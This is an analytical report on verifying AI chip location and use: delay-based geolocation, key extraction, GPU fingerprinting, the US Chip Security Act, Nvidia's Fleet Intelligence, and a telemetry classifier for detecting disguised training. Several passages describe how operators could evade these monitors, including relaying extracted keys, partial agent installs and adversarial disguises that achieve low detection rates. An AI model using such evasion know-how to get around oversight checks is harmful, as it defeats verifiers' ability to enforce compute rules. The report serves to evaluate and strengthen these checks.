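*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested the circle method on rented GPUs. Many rented GPUs, especially consumer models, don't give the customer a signed identity, so Alpay and Alpay wrote a program that an ordinary customer can run instead. It measures the GPU's internal timing and combines the result with a location check in a small file they call a topology certificate.

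The landmarks were devices with published positions, including those of RIPE Atlas, a public internet measurement network. The researchers checked whether the delays were compatible with the provider's declared site and with decoy sites elsewhere.

| Machine | Landmarks used | Smallest circle (radius) | Placed within | Decoys rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | no figure given | 9 |
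| Nvidia V100 | 167 | 298 km | 270 km of the declared site | 11 of 11 |
| Nvidia B200 | 168 | 79 km | 44 km of the declared site | 11 of 11 |

Alpay and Alpay report that the Sofia test rejected 9 of 11 decoys, but their list contains only ten decoys plus Sofia. The one decoy that passed was Reykjavik, about 3,700 kilometres from Sofia. They ruled it out with other evidence, including that a Bulgarian company ran the network. The nine rejected decoys were all on other continents, and each was more than 3,000 kilometres outside at least one circle. The test shows that distant landmarks can establish roughly which continent a machine is on, but it provides no evidence that they can distinguish neighbouring countries.

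The location estimate for the B200 was much better because a nearby landmark got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds. Of the 169 landmarks that answered in that run, one reported a reply too fast to be physically possible from its registered position. Accepting that measurement would have ruled out the B200's true site. Alpay and Alpay discarded it because the other 168 landmarks agreed with each other. This approach works as long as most landmarks are correct.

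In the B200 run, the landmarks timed replies from an open network port on the rented machine. The circles therefore apply to whatever answered at that port, and the GPU itself didn't have to reply. Alpay and Alpay present the method as a check on cooperative hosts and didn't test it against a provider trying to deceive them.

Even a 79-kilometre circle can cover a whole city and its suburbs. That precision is usually enough for export control, but an operator bound by a treaty could move chips from a declared data center to a secret one across town and still pass the location check.

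A best-guess method did well in a smaller test. In *GeoFINDR*, Ider and Laurent (2025) used one computer in Evry, 25 kilometres south of Paris, to stand in for a rented cloud machine. Their program measures the delay between the machine and about 16 landmarks, then looks for other landmarks with similar delays to the same 16. It assumes these are probably near the machine and calculates their weighted centre. If the result is more than 100 kilometres from the starting point, it repeats the search from the new position.

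Ider and Laurent declared 24 positions for the computer, one true and 23 false. The program's estimates were about 22 kilometres from the true position on average. That is close to the distance between Evry and Paris, so the estimates may have reflected the dense group of landmarks in Paris more than the computer's location.

They then removed all landmarks in the Paris area, which left the nearest one 135 kilometres away. The average error for the false declarations rose to 164 kilometres, and only 4 of the 24 estimates were within 50 kilometres. When the operator told the truth, the estimate was 304 kilometres off. The program's threshold for flagging a declaration as false was 100 kilometres, so it would have wrongly flagged the true declaration.

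Ider and Laurent conclude that the program can detect false positions even without nearby landmarks. However, the false positions they tested were on average about 3,400 kilometres from the true ones, which makes them easy to reject. A false claim to be in Paris would have passed, because Paris is well within 100 kilometres of Evry. The operator's only deception in these tests was to declare a false position. Ider and Laurent left private lines, tunnels and tampering for future work.

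Engineers have also run a timed, signed exchange on the H100. A small team built the prototype in a few weeks with off-the-shelf software, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary and give no sample size or error, so it is evidence that the protocol can run on an H100 but not of how accurate it is. The technology already has commercial uses, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Nvidia is developing a version for its optional software, and the Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location checks on exported chips.

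The Foundation for American Innovation puts the median accuracy of delay-based methods at about 60 miles (97 kilometres) and says this gives nearly perfect accuracy in identifying the country. I think that is too optimistic, because half of the errors are larger than the median, and Gdańsk in Poland is only about 100 kilometres from Kaliningrad in Russia. The claim is more plausible for chips far from the border of any country where they are forbidden.

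### If someone extracts the key

A timed reply shows where the key is, so it helps locate the chip only if the key is still inside it. If an operator extracted the key and copied it to a server in Singapore, that server could give fast, valid replies while the chip was in Hainan, and the verifier would clear the chip.

James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia puts the key directly on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove. An attacker would need highly specialised tools, but the operator possesses the chip and may have years to work on it.

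Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, are more worried. They cite an August 2025 Nvidia white paper as evidence that Confidential Compute, the security system that includes the key, isn't designed to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. They conclude that a well-equipped attacker might be able to extract the keys, though they didn't try it.

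The server's main processor may also be a weak point. Intel's service can check the GPU together with a protected area on that processor, and researchers have repeatedly broken such areas on Intel and AMD processors. A location check that relied on both the GPU and the protected area would be only as secure as the weaker of the two.

The risk from key extraction depends on who operates the chips. If each chip has its own key and an attacker has to open the chip to get it, hiding 10,000 chips would mean extracting 10,000 keys. That may be too much work for a smuggler, but a government hiding a large cluster has more money and more to gain. A flaw that exposed keys through software would be worse, because an attacker could use it on many chips at once.

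*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. O'Gara and colleagues consider it essential that chips robustly resist tampering, potentially including tampering by states. Until chips do, a valid signature is much better evidence about an ordinary company than about a rival government.

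### Recognising a chip by its physical variation

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model, so that there is no key to steal. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter. Each unit records the number it finds there, which shows when it arrived relative to the others. The order varies from chip to chip, and the program repeats the race many times to build a fingerprint.

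A single fingerprint per chip would be easy to copy, so the program takes a starting number, called a seed, that changes the conditions of the race and therefore the fingerprint. Before a chip is sold, the maker would record its fingerprints for many secret seeds. To check the chip later, the verifier would send it one of those seeds that had not been used before and compare the fingerprint it returns with the recorded one.

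Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran it ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. From each set of ten runs, they used eight as the record and two as tests. The program matched each test fingerprint to the most similar one on record.

A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval: 97.3% to 99.5%). Using the better match from a pair of runs raised this to 100% (interval: 98.5% to 100%). Random guessing would have been right about 4% of the time, so the chips do have distinguishable fingerprints.

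The result is less certain than the intervals suggest. They are about as wide as 480 independent runs or 240 independent pairs would give, but all the runs and pairs came from the same 24 chips. Another batch might contain two chips that are hard to tell apart. There are 276 possible pairs among 24 chips and about 50 million among 10,000, so close matches are much more likely in a large cluster. Tee and Happel expect that telling more chips apart would take more fingerprints per chip.

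False alarms could also be a problem. If 1.2% of single runs failed, a check of 10,000 honest chips would produce about 120 mismatches. No paired runs failed, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of 1.5%, or 150 mismatches. The verifier could repeat the check on those chips, which would help if the errors were random but not if some chips had changed permanently.

The test also doesn't measure how often a substituted chip would be detected. Every chip in it was on record, so choosing the most similar fingerprint could always give the right answer. A real operator might respond with a chip that the maker had never recorded. The verifier would then need a threshold for how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match, and that threshold would have to allow for the large variation that Tee and Happel occasionally saw between runs on the same chip.

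Combining the fingerprint with a location check creates another difficulty, because each fingerprint run takes about 2.9 seconds. In that time, a signal in fibre could travel 290,000 kilometres and back. The verifier would have to subtract the expected running time from the measured delay, and a 1% error in that time, or 29 milliseconds, would change the distance estimate by 2,900 kilometres, more than the distance from Singapore to Hainan.

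Tee and Happel recognise that an operator might speed up the program and use the time saved to hide that the chip has moved. They didn't measure location in their experiment, so nobody yet knows how small a circle the combined method could narrow the location to. For that circle to be small enough to be useful, the program's running time would have to be much shorter or extremely predictable.

They also list ageing, transport, restarts and temperature changes as possible causes of a changed fingerprint that still need testing. It is also not yet known whether an operator could imitate a chip well enough to answer without it. Tee and Happel suggest developing several different fingerprinting programs, so that an operator who had defeated the known ones would still risk being caught by a new one.

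Alpay and Alpay fingerprint a chip by measuring how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the chip's memory. The fingerprint hardly changed on an Nvidia RTX 5090 that ran at full load for six hours. This is some evidence that the fingerprint is stable, but six hours is a small part of a chip's working life.

They also report telling two GPUs apart with 100% accuracy, but the two were different models with different numbers of processing units. Unlike Tee and Happel, they didn't test their method on two chips of the same model. Their measurements are more useful for checking which model a chip is. The V100, H200 and B200 each have a recognisable memory layout, so a provider that billed for a B200 and supplied a V100 would probably be caught.

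### Chips that don't answer

All of these methods work only if the chip is switched on and can reach a landmark. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a delay check provides little information while chips are being shipped or stored, like the boxed servers at Megaspeed. It also doesn't work in a data center that the operator keeps off the internet, as a military operator might.

Timing can check far more running chips than inspection can. An inspector might check 294 chips out of 10,000, but a server could challenge all 10,000 every day. The challenges would reveal nothing about the chips' work, which should make operators more willing to accept them. If a chip responded on Monday but not on Tuesday, the verifier would also know roughly when it went missing.

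The verifier would still have to decide what to do when chips stop responding. If 100 of the 10,000 stopped, they might be broken, in storage or on their way to another country. The verifier could allow a certain number to be unresponsive for a limited time, and send inspectors if the operator exceeded that allowance. A time limit of several weeks would let the operator move the chips and set them up elsewhere before an inspection, but with a limit of one day, the verifier would send inspectors when chips were only undergoing routine repairs.

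## Location checks in US law and in Nvidia's software

US law may soon require a report when an exported chip stops responding. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to write a reporting rule. The rule would require a report to BIS whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes this clause from the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. The rule would first allow a "reasonable time", set by Commerce, to verify or repair the checking mechanism.

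An earlier draft from the House Rules Committee required a report only when there was credible information that a chip was in the wrong place. The newer wording could produce many more reports, because a slow reply also fails to confirm a chip's location. If 1% of a million exported chips failed a check, BIS would receive 10,000 reports, most of them probably about chips that had never moved.

### What counts as a check

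The bill covers advanced AI chips in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The eight House members who introduced it in May 2025 wanted chip makers to include location-verification technology in chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The March 2026 version instead requires a "chip security mechanism", which doesn't have to be part of the chip.

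Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three kinds of location check: inspections of the facility, sworn declarations by the company, and location signals from the chip. Press reports call the declarations "attestations", but they are statements made by people and involve no secret key. On Rehman's reading, Commerce would choose the kind of check, and one kind would be enough.

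A sworn declaration is the easiest of these to defeat, because a company that plans to disappear has little to fear from signing a false one. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smugglers usually work through a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia. The company imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

Inspections are much more effective if the operator can't prepare for them. However, the bill calls for "periodic" audits, and Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that these don't have to be random or at short notice.

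Infobae, an Argentine news site, describes a processor that sends its position when it connects. A position that the chip's software reports is easier to falsify than one that a trusted server calculates by timing signed replies from the chip.

### What the bill leaves out

The Chip Security Act would not give anyone the power to disable a diverted chip. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Act, which he cosponsors, includes only the tracking. According to Infobae, he will propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting.

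Many chips already abroad would also fall outside the requirement. The clause Rehman quotes applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it doesn't seem to cover a chip that stays where it is with the same owner.

Location checks can't show who is using a chip over the internet either. A separate Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers remote use. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. A data center in Malaysia could pass every location check while renting its chips to a Chinese company that the rule is meant to exclude.

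Representative Bill Huizenga, the Republican who sponsors the House bill, seems to have had this gap in mind when he filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee in June 2026. The amendment would have the government look for ways to verify whether anyone had illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, analyse the costs, and recommend a set of mechanisms.

### From a House bill to the defence bill

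The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The committee's version had looser deadlines than the 2025 version, giving Commerce a year instead of 180 days to start requiring security mechanisms.

Under the committee's text, the government would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms. If Commerce then chose to require them, it could take another two years to do so. If the bill became law in December 2026 with those deadlines, basic checks would be compulsory by December 2027, but stronger ones might not be until the end of 2030.

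Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, together with two other bills on chip exports. This makes passage more likely because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. But in 2025 Nvidia led a successful campaign to remove another chip bill from the package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

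On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed to go into the final package. Eastland attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, who said the bills had changed little. The Chip Security Act was therefore likely to become law, but in early December the package was still unpublished and Congress had not yet passed it.

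### Whether the technology is ready

The bill's sponsors have said since 2025 that the technology already exists. Foster told Reuters that much of it was built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, disagrees. Transformer reported that in July 2025 the association and other industry groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

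Nvidia may have been more optimistic in private. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had reacted to the requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America, relaying the interview, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm it. Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, so his account isn't neutral.

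The disagreement is partly about what "ready" means. A signed, timed exchange has already run on Nvidia's H100, so a basic check is possible on at least some chips. The trade group also represents other chip makers, whose products may not have suitable keys. It is fair to call the checks' accuracy "untested" across hundreds of thousands of chips, or against a smuggler trying to defeat them.

How soon location checks could be ready also depends on which mechanism Commerce chooses. Transformer reports that major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, while IAPS thought location checks using existing keys could be ready in as little as six months. The one-year deadline is therefore realistic for a software update to recent chips but not for a new hardware design.

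### Backdoors and foreign buyers

China's main cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could be backdoors that give the US access to secure systems. Nvidia denies this, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT World. In 2025 the company also said its chips contained no "kill switches", hidden functions for disabling them remotely.

A timed exchange doesn't need a backdoor, since it reveals nothing about the chip's data. The bill's supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reject comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that let US law enforcement read private messages, and note that the bill forbids such backdoors. But a US law against backdoors is unlikely to satisfy a Chinese regulator who worries that the US might install one secretly.

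Other objections would apply even if the US government acted in good faith. The location feature is extra software with a network connection, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that it could give attackers a new way into the systems the chips run. ITI, another trade group, argues in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that the March 2026 version could lead to "workload verification methods", which would report what customers' chips are doing. Such methods would be far more intrusive than a location check and would give customers better reason to refuse.

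Some opponents of the bill expect foreign customers to buy chips elsewhere. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares the bill with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. He voted for that law and now thinks it encouraged foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. He also points out that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

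The satellite comparison is the better of his two arguments. Huawei's growth is weak evidence about location checks because it happened in China, where US rules already restrict Nvidia's sales, and before the US required any such checks. The buyers who matter for this bill are those in places such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, who can still get American chips and might object to having them tracked.

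### Comparing the cost of signals and inspections

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most systematic comparison of location checks. The paper, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judges whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals meet all four criteria. Video inspections, inspections by post, GPS and inventory software all fail to meet the security criterion, and some have other weaknesses.

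Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that the researchers had simulated more than 10 million scenarios and that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. CSET concludes that timed signals are more cost-effective and that their advantage grows with the number of chips.

This is probably because most of the cost of timed signals is fixed. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $2.50 to $12.50 per chip if it covers a million chips. If the same servers covered ten million chips, the cost per chip would be a tenth of that. Inspections don't get cheaper in this way, because each additional site needs another visit.

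All ten million scenarios come from one model. The ranking holds across the range of costs and smuggling patterns that the researchers tried, but the scenarios can't establish how often real smugglers would defeat a timed signal, since nobody has measured that.

CSET expects a location system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but thinks the system's serious weaknesses have had too little attention. It recommends using timed signals to find suspicious cases and inspectors to investigate them. Companies could choose their own method at first, so BIS could see what works before deciding whether to require a particular one.

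The bill is more permissive than CSET's criteria. Feldgoise and his colleagues would let companies use any method that passes all four tests, but the bill also allows sworn declarations and, according to Eastland, inventory monitoring. An exporter could therefore comply by using a method that CSET considers insecure.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates the government's own costs under the bill at $12 million between 2026 and 2031. That would hardly pay for five years of even the cheapest landmark network, so the estimate presumably leaves most of the cost of the checks to companies.

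### How Fleet Intelligence works

While Congress was debating the bill, Nvidia developed its own location check. Its Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in December 2025, monitors large numbers of GPUs and was originally optional for operators. The operator installs a program called an agent on its own machines. Nvidia said in a statement quoted by TRT World that the agent uses GPU telemetry to monitor the "health, integrity and inventory" of the operator's chips.

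The location feature uses the same principle as the timed exchange. An Nvidia official told reporters that the software estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and that it relies on the confidential-computing functions of recent GPUs, which include the chip's secret key. Nvidia planned to support its Blackwell chips first and was looking at ways to include the older Hopper and Ampere models. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, which are already in use.

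According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed that the software could identify the country a chip is in but wouldn't say whether it would work against smuggling. Country-level precision would show that a chip had moved from Malaysia to China, but not that it had moved between two data centers in Malaysia, even if the export license covered only one of them.

On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive appeared before the Senate committee, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that they will use the software to show which chips they have, and where, when the Commerce Department audits them. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery to check that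 the chips are still there.

Nvidia says its software already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That is fewer than the roughly 136,000 chips that Megaspeed alone appears to have imported, based on customs data. If each covered GPU had the capacity of two or three H100s, they would make up about 1% to 1.5% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's older count. Nvidia's figure may also include chips in the US, where diversion to China is a different problem.

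The new requirement will increase this coverage, but it targets companies that run chips. A shell company that buys servers only to send them to China has no reason to install the software. Nvidia could still catch it if every overseas chip had to report from its approved site by a deadline, because the diverted chips would be missing from the reports. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties will be.

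### What a tool installed by the operator can prove

The operator controls the agent software, but tampering with it can't make the chip seem closer than it is if Nvidia's server times the reply and checks the chip's signature itself. If the agent did the timing and sent Nvidia the result, the operator might be able to change the reported time.

The inventory is harder to trust because an agent can report only on the machines where it is running. An operator with 10,000 chips could install it on 9,000 and send the other 1,000 elsewhere, and all 9,000 replies would be genuine. Nvidia or the Commerce Department would need an independent record of the operator's chips, such as a registry, to notice the missing 1,000.

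Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the result, because it would be checking its own customers for the government and could lose sales if it found diversion. In 2025 its chief executive said there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion, and in October 2026 the company still described the known amount as negligible, according to Infobae. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, whereas Fleet Intelligence uses Nvidia's servers.

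There is little evidence that the software works. The CBS News, TechRadar and Eastland reports on Nvidia's announcement give no error rate, independent test or example of a diverted chip that the software caught. The figure of 100,000 GPUs shows that operators can install the software on a large scale, but not how many chips it assigns to the wrong country or can't locate at all.

Existing methods have already uncovered some smuggling. Feldgoise told Tavenner that US indictments and journalists had exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. BIS finds its leads in trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and overseas inspections. Fleet Intelligence would be useful if it helped find cases that these sources miss, or helped find cases sooner.

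Independent testers could do a basic test without much difficulty by running the software on chips at known sites, including some near borders and some with slow connections, and counting how often it gave the wrong country. If 3,000 independent checks produced no false alarms, the testers could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below about 0.1%. Even at that rate, one round of checks on 100,000 GPUs could wrongly flag up to 100. The testers would need many different sites, because repeated checks on one connection would mostly measure the same network route. To measure the detection rate, they would also need people to try to make a chip in one country pass as a chip in another.

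## Detecting training from a chip's own telemetry

A chip can pass every location check while training a model that its operator promised not to train. To find out what the chip is doing, a verifier can use readings the chip already reports, such as power draw and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari tested how well a program can recognise training from these readings alone.

### Why training leaves a trace

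Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. By a common estimate, the forward pass takes about two calculations per token for each of the model's internal numbers, or parameters. The backward pass takes about four more. For a model with N parameters and a text of D tokens:

inference ≈ 2 × N × D calculations

training ≈ 6 × N × D calculations

A model with 10 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations to run inference on a million tokens of text, and about 6 × 10¹⁶ to train on them.

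Rahman and Tajdari argue that this difference gives verifiers a lasting advantage, because the extra calculations also use extra energy. They cite measurements from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where inference uses less power than training.

However, a verifier who sees only the chip's energy use doesn't know how many tokens it processed. Inference on three million tokens takes about as many calculations as training on one million, so a busy inference service can use as much energy as a training run. The energy per calculation also varies, for example with the number format the chip uses. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) concludes that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on how much hidden computation an operator could have done.

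Average arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory, has the same problem. Rahman and Tajdari measured it on an H100 for 286 non-training jobs, which they chose as difficult cases. For 101 of them (35%), it was within the range for training. A verifier therefore also needs to look at how the readings change over time.

Training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update. The two passes are mostly arithmetic and draw a lot of power. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the arithmetic units have less to do and power briefly drops. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, which used a much faster probe outside the chip, found that training stands out most because of the update, which inference lacks. Training also needs extra memory, because the chip must keep intermediate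 results from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them.

A program that reads the power once a second will miss many of these short drops. It can still detect slower cycles, gradual changes in memory use, and combinations of readings that are unusual for inference.

### From nine readings to a verdict

Rahman and Tajdari collected their readings through the Nvidia Management Library, standard software for monitoring Nvidia GPUs. They recorded nine quantities: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the data sent and received over the link to the rest of the computer. Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides these readings, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the GPU.

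Their program turns the readings into a verdict in four steps:

1. It takes one set of nine readings per second and groups them into 30-second windows. A new window starts every 15 seconds.
2. For each window it calculates 166 features. Of these, 117 are simple statistics, such as the average and the highest value of each reading. Others describe changes over time, such as whether memory use is climbing or whether the power resembles the power 10 seconds earlier.
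3. It passes the features to a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and the trees' combined answers give a probability that the GPU is training.
4. It flags the window if the probability is above a threshold.

For practical use, the researchers divided the decision into two questions: whether the GPU is doing machine learning and, if so, whether it is training. To answer the second, the program ignores absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed and uses only patterns, which makes it less likely to memorise how much power a particular chip or model uses.

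They also tried simpler programs, including logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. It reached 89.8% accuracy, compared with 98.2% for the random forest. Some of the evidence of training therefore lies in combinations of features that a weighted sum can't capture.

The data came from 1,404 runs totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised, and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs. The researchers used nine GPU models, six for data centers and three for consumers, and the largest AI model they trained had 70 billion parameters. They report 162 different workloads, but their breakdowns add up to 149 or 152.

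To check the GPU's power readings, they also connected a desktop computer to a smart plug that measured its total power. During ordinary jobs, the power at the plug rose by 0.97 watts for every extra watt the GPU reported, with a typical error of 38 watts. The readings were therefore reasonably accurate when nobody interfered with them.

### What the classifier caught

The results depend heavily on what the classifier had seen before each test.

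| Test | Result | What was new to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All runs pooled, including disguised ones | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms | The particular run |
| Undisguised work on another GPU model | At least 99.4% accuracy | The GPU model |
| 18 kinds of disguise | 95.2% detected on average | The kind of disguise |
| The same 18, plus 2 by attackers who knew the classifier | 92.2% detected on average | The kind of disguise |
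| Only the 2 by attackers who knew the classifier | 43% and 87% detected | The kind of disguise |
| 4 kinds of disguise on machines with up to eight GPUs | At least 99.6% detected | The kind of disguise |

The 98.2% is a poor guide to how the classifier would handle a new disguise, because it had probably seen other runs with the disguises it was tested on. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* gives 98.2% as the average over twenty held-out kinds of disguise, but Rahman and Tajdari's detailed results for those twenty average 92.2%.

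Even 92.2% may overstate how often the classifier would catch an operator who can choose a disguise. It caught 15 of the 20 kinds of disguise more than 90% of the time, but the other five only 87.4%, 87.3%, 80.4%, 59.1% and 42.6% of the time. The disguise with the 59.1% rate came from the first round of the contest, when the attacker knew nothing about the classifier's internals.

The lowest rate, 42.6%, is an average over three variants of one disguise, so the classifier must have caught at least one variant no more than 42.6% of the time. The 87.4% is an average over eight variants.

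The result for unfamiliar GPU models is more encouraging. Rahman and Tajdari developed the classifier on eight models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. It made no errors on eight of the nine. On the other, Nvidia's B200, they report an accuracy of 99.4% in the text and 99.8% in the detailed results. The test used a new GPU but not necessarily new jobs, since the other eight models had probably run many of the same ones. The classifier also needed data from a variety of chips. When the researchers developed it on a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data center GPUs was often below 50%.

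They also report 100% accuracy on new undisguised runs when the classifier already has data from the same GPU models. That is hard to reconcile with the 3.06% false-alarm rate, because none of the permitted jobs were disguised, so every false alarm was an error on an undisguised run. The two figures may come from dividing the data differently, but a verifier would be safer planning for the higher error rate.

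### False alarms across 10,000 GPUs

Suppose a data center has 10,000 GPUs, all doing permitted work. With a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, the classifier would flag about 306 of them in an average 30-second window. A day contains 2,880 of these windows, so the verifier would receive about 880,000 false alarms a day.

The verifier could respond only when the classifier flags the same GPU in five separate windows in a row. If the errors were independent, the chance of this happening to a permitted job in any given five windows would be 0.0306⁵, or about 1 in 37 million. The whole data center would produce less than one false alarm a day. At a detection rate of 98.9% per window, the classifier would still flag a training GPU in all five windows about 95% of the time.

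But the errors are almost certainly not independent. In the study, each window shares half its readings with the next, and even windows with no readings in common usually record the same job. In the worst case, the classifier would flag the same 306 GPUs in every window, and checking more windows would not clear any of them.

Rahman and Tajdari's results provide some evidence that particular jobs cause many of the errors. Accuracy was 98.15% with 5-second windows of readings and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 to 120 seconds. If the errors were mostly random, the longest windows should have removed most of them.

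The reported rates imply about 380 false alarms in roughly 12,300 windows of permitted work. Since a run had 19 windows on average, they could all come from about 20 runs that the classifier consistently got wrong. They could also be scattered over hundreds of runs, in which case waiting for repeated flags would work well. Rahman and Tajdari don't report how the false alarms were distributed.

The number of flags could also vary a lot from day to day. If all 10,000 GPUs were running one large inference service, their readings would be similar, and the classifier might flag almost all of them or almost none.

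A higher threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would produce about 10 flags per window instead of 306. But the study gives error rates for only one threshold, so it is unclear how much more training the classifier would miss. A verifier could find a suitable threshold during a trial period, while inspectors on site confirmed that only permitted work was running.

Such a trial would be useful anyway, because a real data center's jobs may differ from those in the study. Rahman and Tajdari list inference for many simultaneous users, data processing and predictive analytics among the work they didn't test. AI companies run inference for many users to answer customers' questions, so the false-alarm rate for one of the most common permitted jobs is unknown.

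The classifier estimates whether a GPU is training, but many rules would allow some training, such as adapting a finished model to a customer's documents, so even a correct flag doesn't establish a violation. The classifier is best suited to sites where the rules forbid all training. Elsewhere, the verifier would have to work out which flagged GPUs belonged to the same job and how long the job ran before estimating whether it exceeded a limit.

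### Whether defenders have the advantage

Rahman and Tajdari's main evidence that defenders have the advantage is their five-round contest. In each round, they created new disguises, tested them against the classifier, and then retrained it on examples of them. After retraining, it caught every kind of disguise it had seen. They also retrained it with each kind of disguise left out in turn, to measure how well it detected kinds it hadn't seen.

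| Round | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining on the other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, attacker knows the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Over the first four rounds, the classifier became much better at detecting disguises it had not seen. After retraining, its worst detection rate on a single GPU rose from 59% to 98%. This supports the idea that disguises share features and that learning some disguises helps the classifier detect others.

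The rates before retraining are worse for the defender, and closer to what a verifier would face if an operator invented a new kind of disguise. The worst of these rates rose from 6% in the first round to 71% in the fourth, but fell back to 6% once the attacker knew how the classifier worked.

The defender in this contest also had information that a real verifier would lack. After each round, the researchers gave the classifier labels showing which runs were disguised training. A cheating operator would not provide those labels, so the verifier would have to invent its own disguises and hope they resembled the operator's.

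Rahman and Tajdari call the final round a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. But an attacker might not need to steal it, because the researchers have released it publicly, and a government would probably insist on inspecting a rival's monitoring software before allowing it into its own data centers.

The length of a large training run may help the verifier. If the classifier flagged 43% of the windows in every disguised run, half an hour of separate windows would produce about 26 flags on each GPU, compared with about two for an average permitted job. The verifier could easily tell them apart. But a rate of 43% could also mean that the classifier nearly always catches one variant of the disguise and hardly ever catches the others. An operator using one of the others could then train for months without becoming much more likely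 to be caught.

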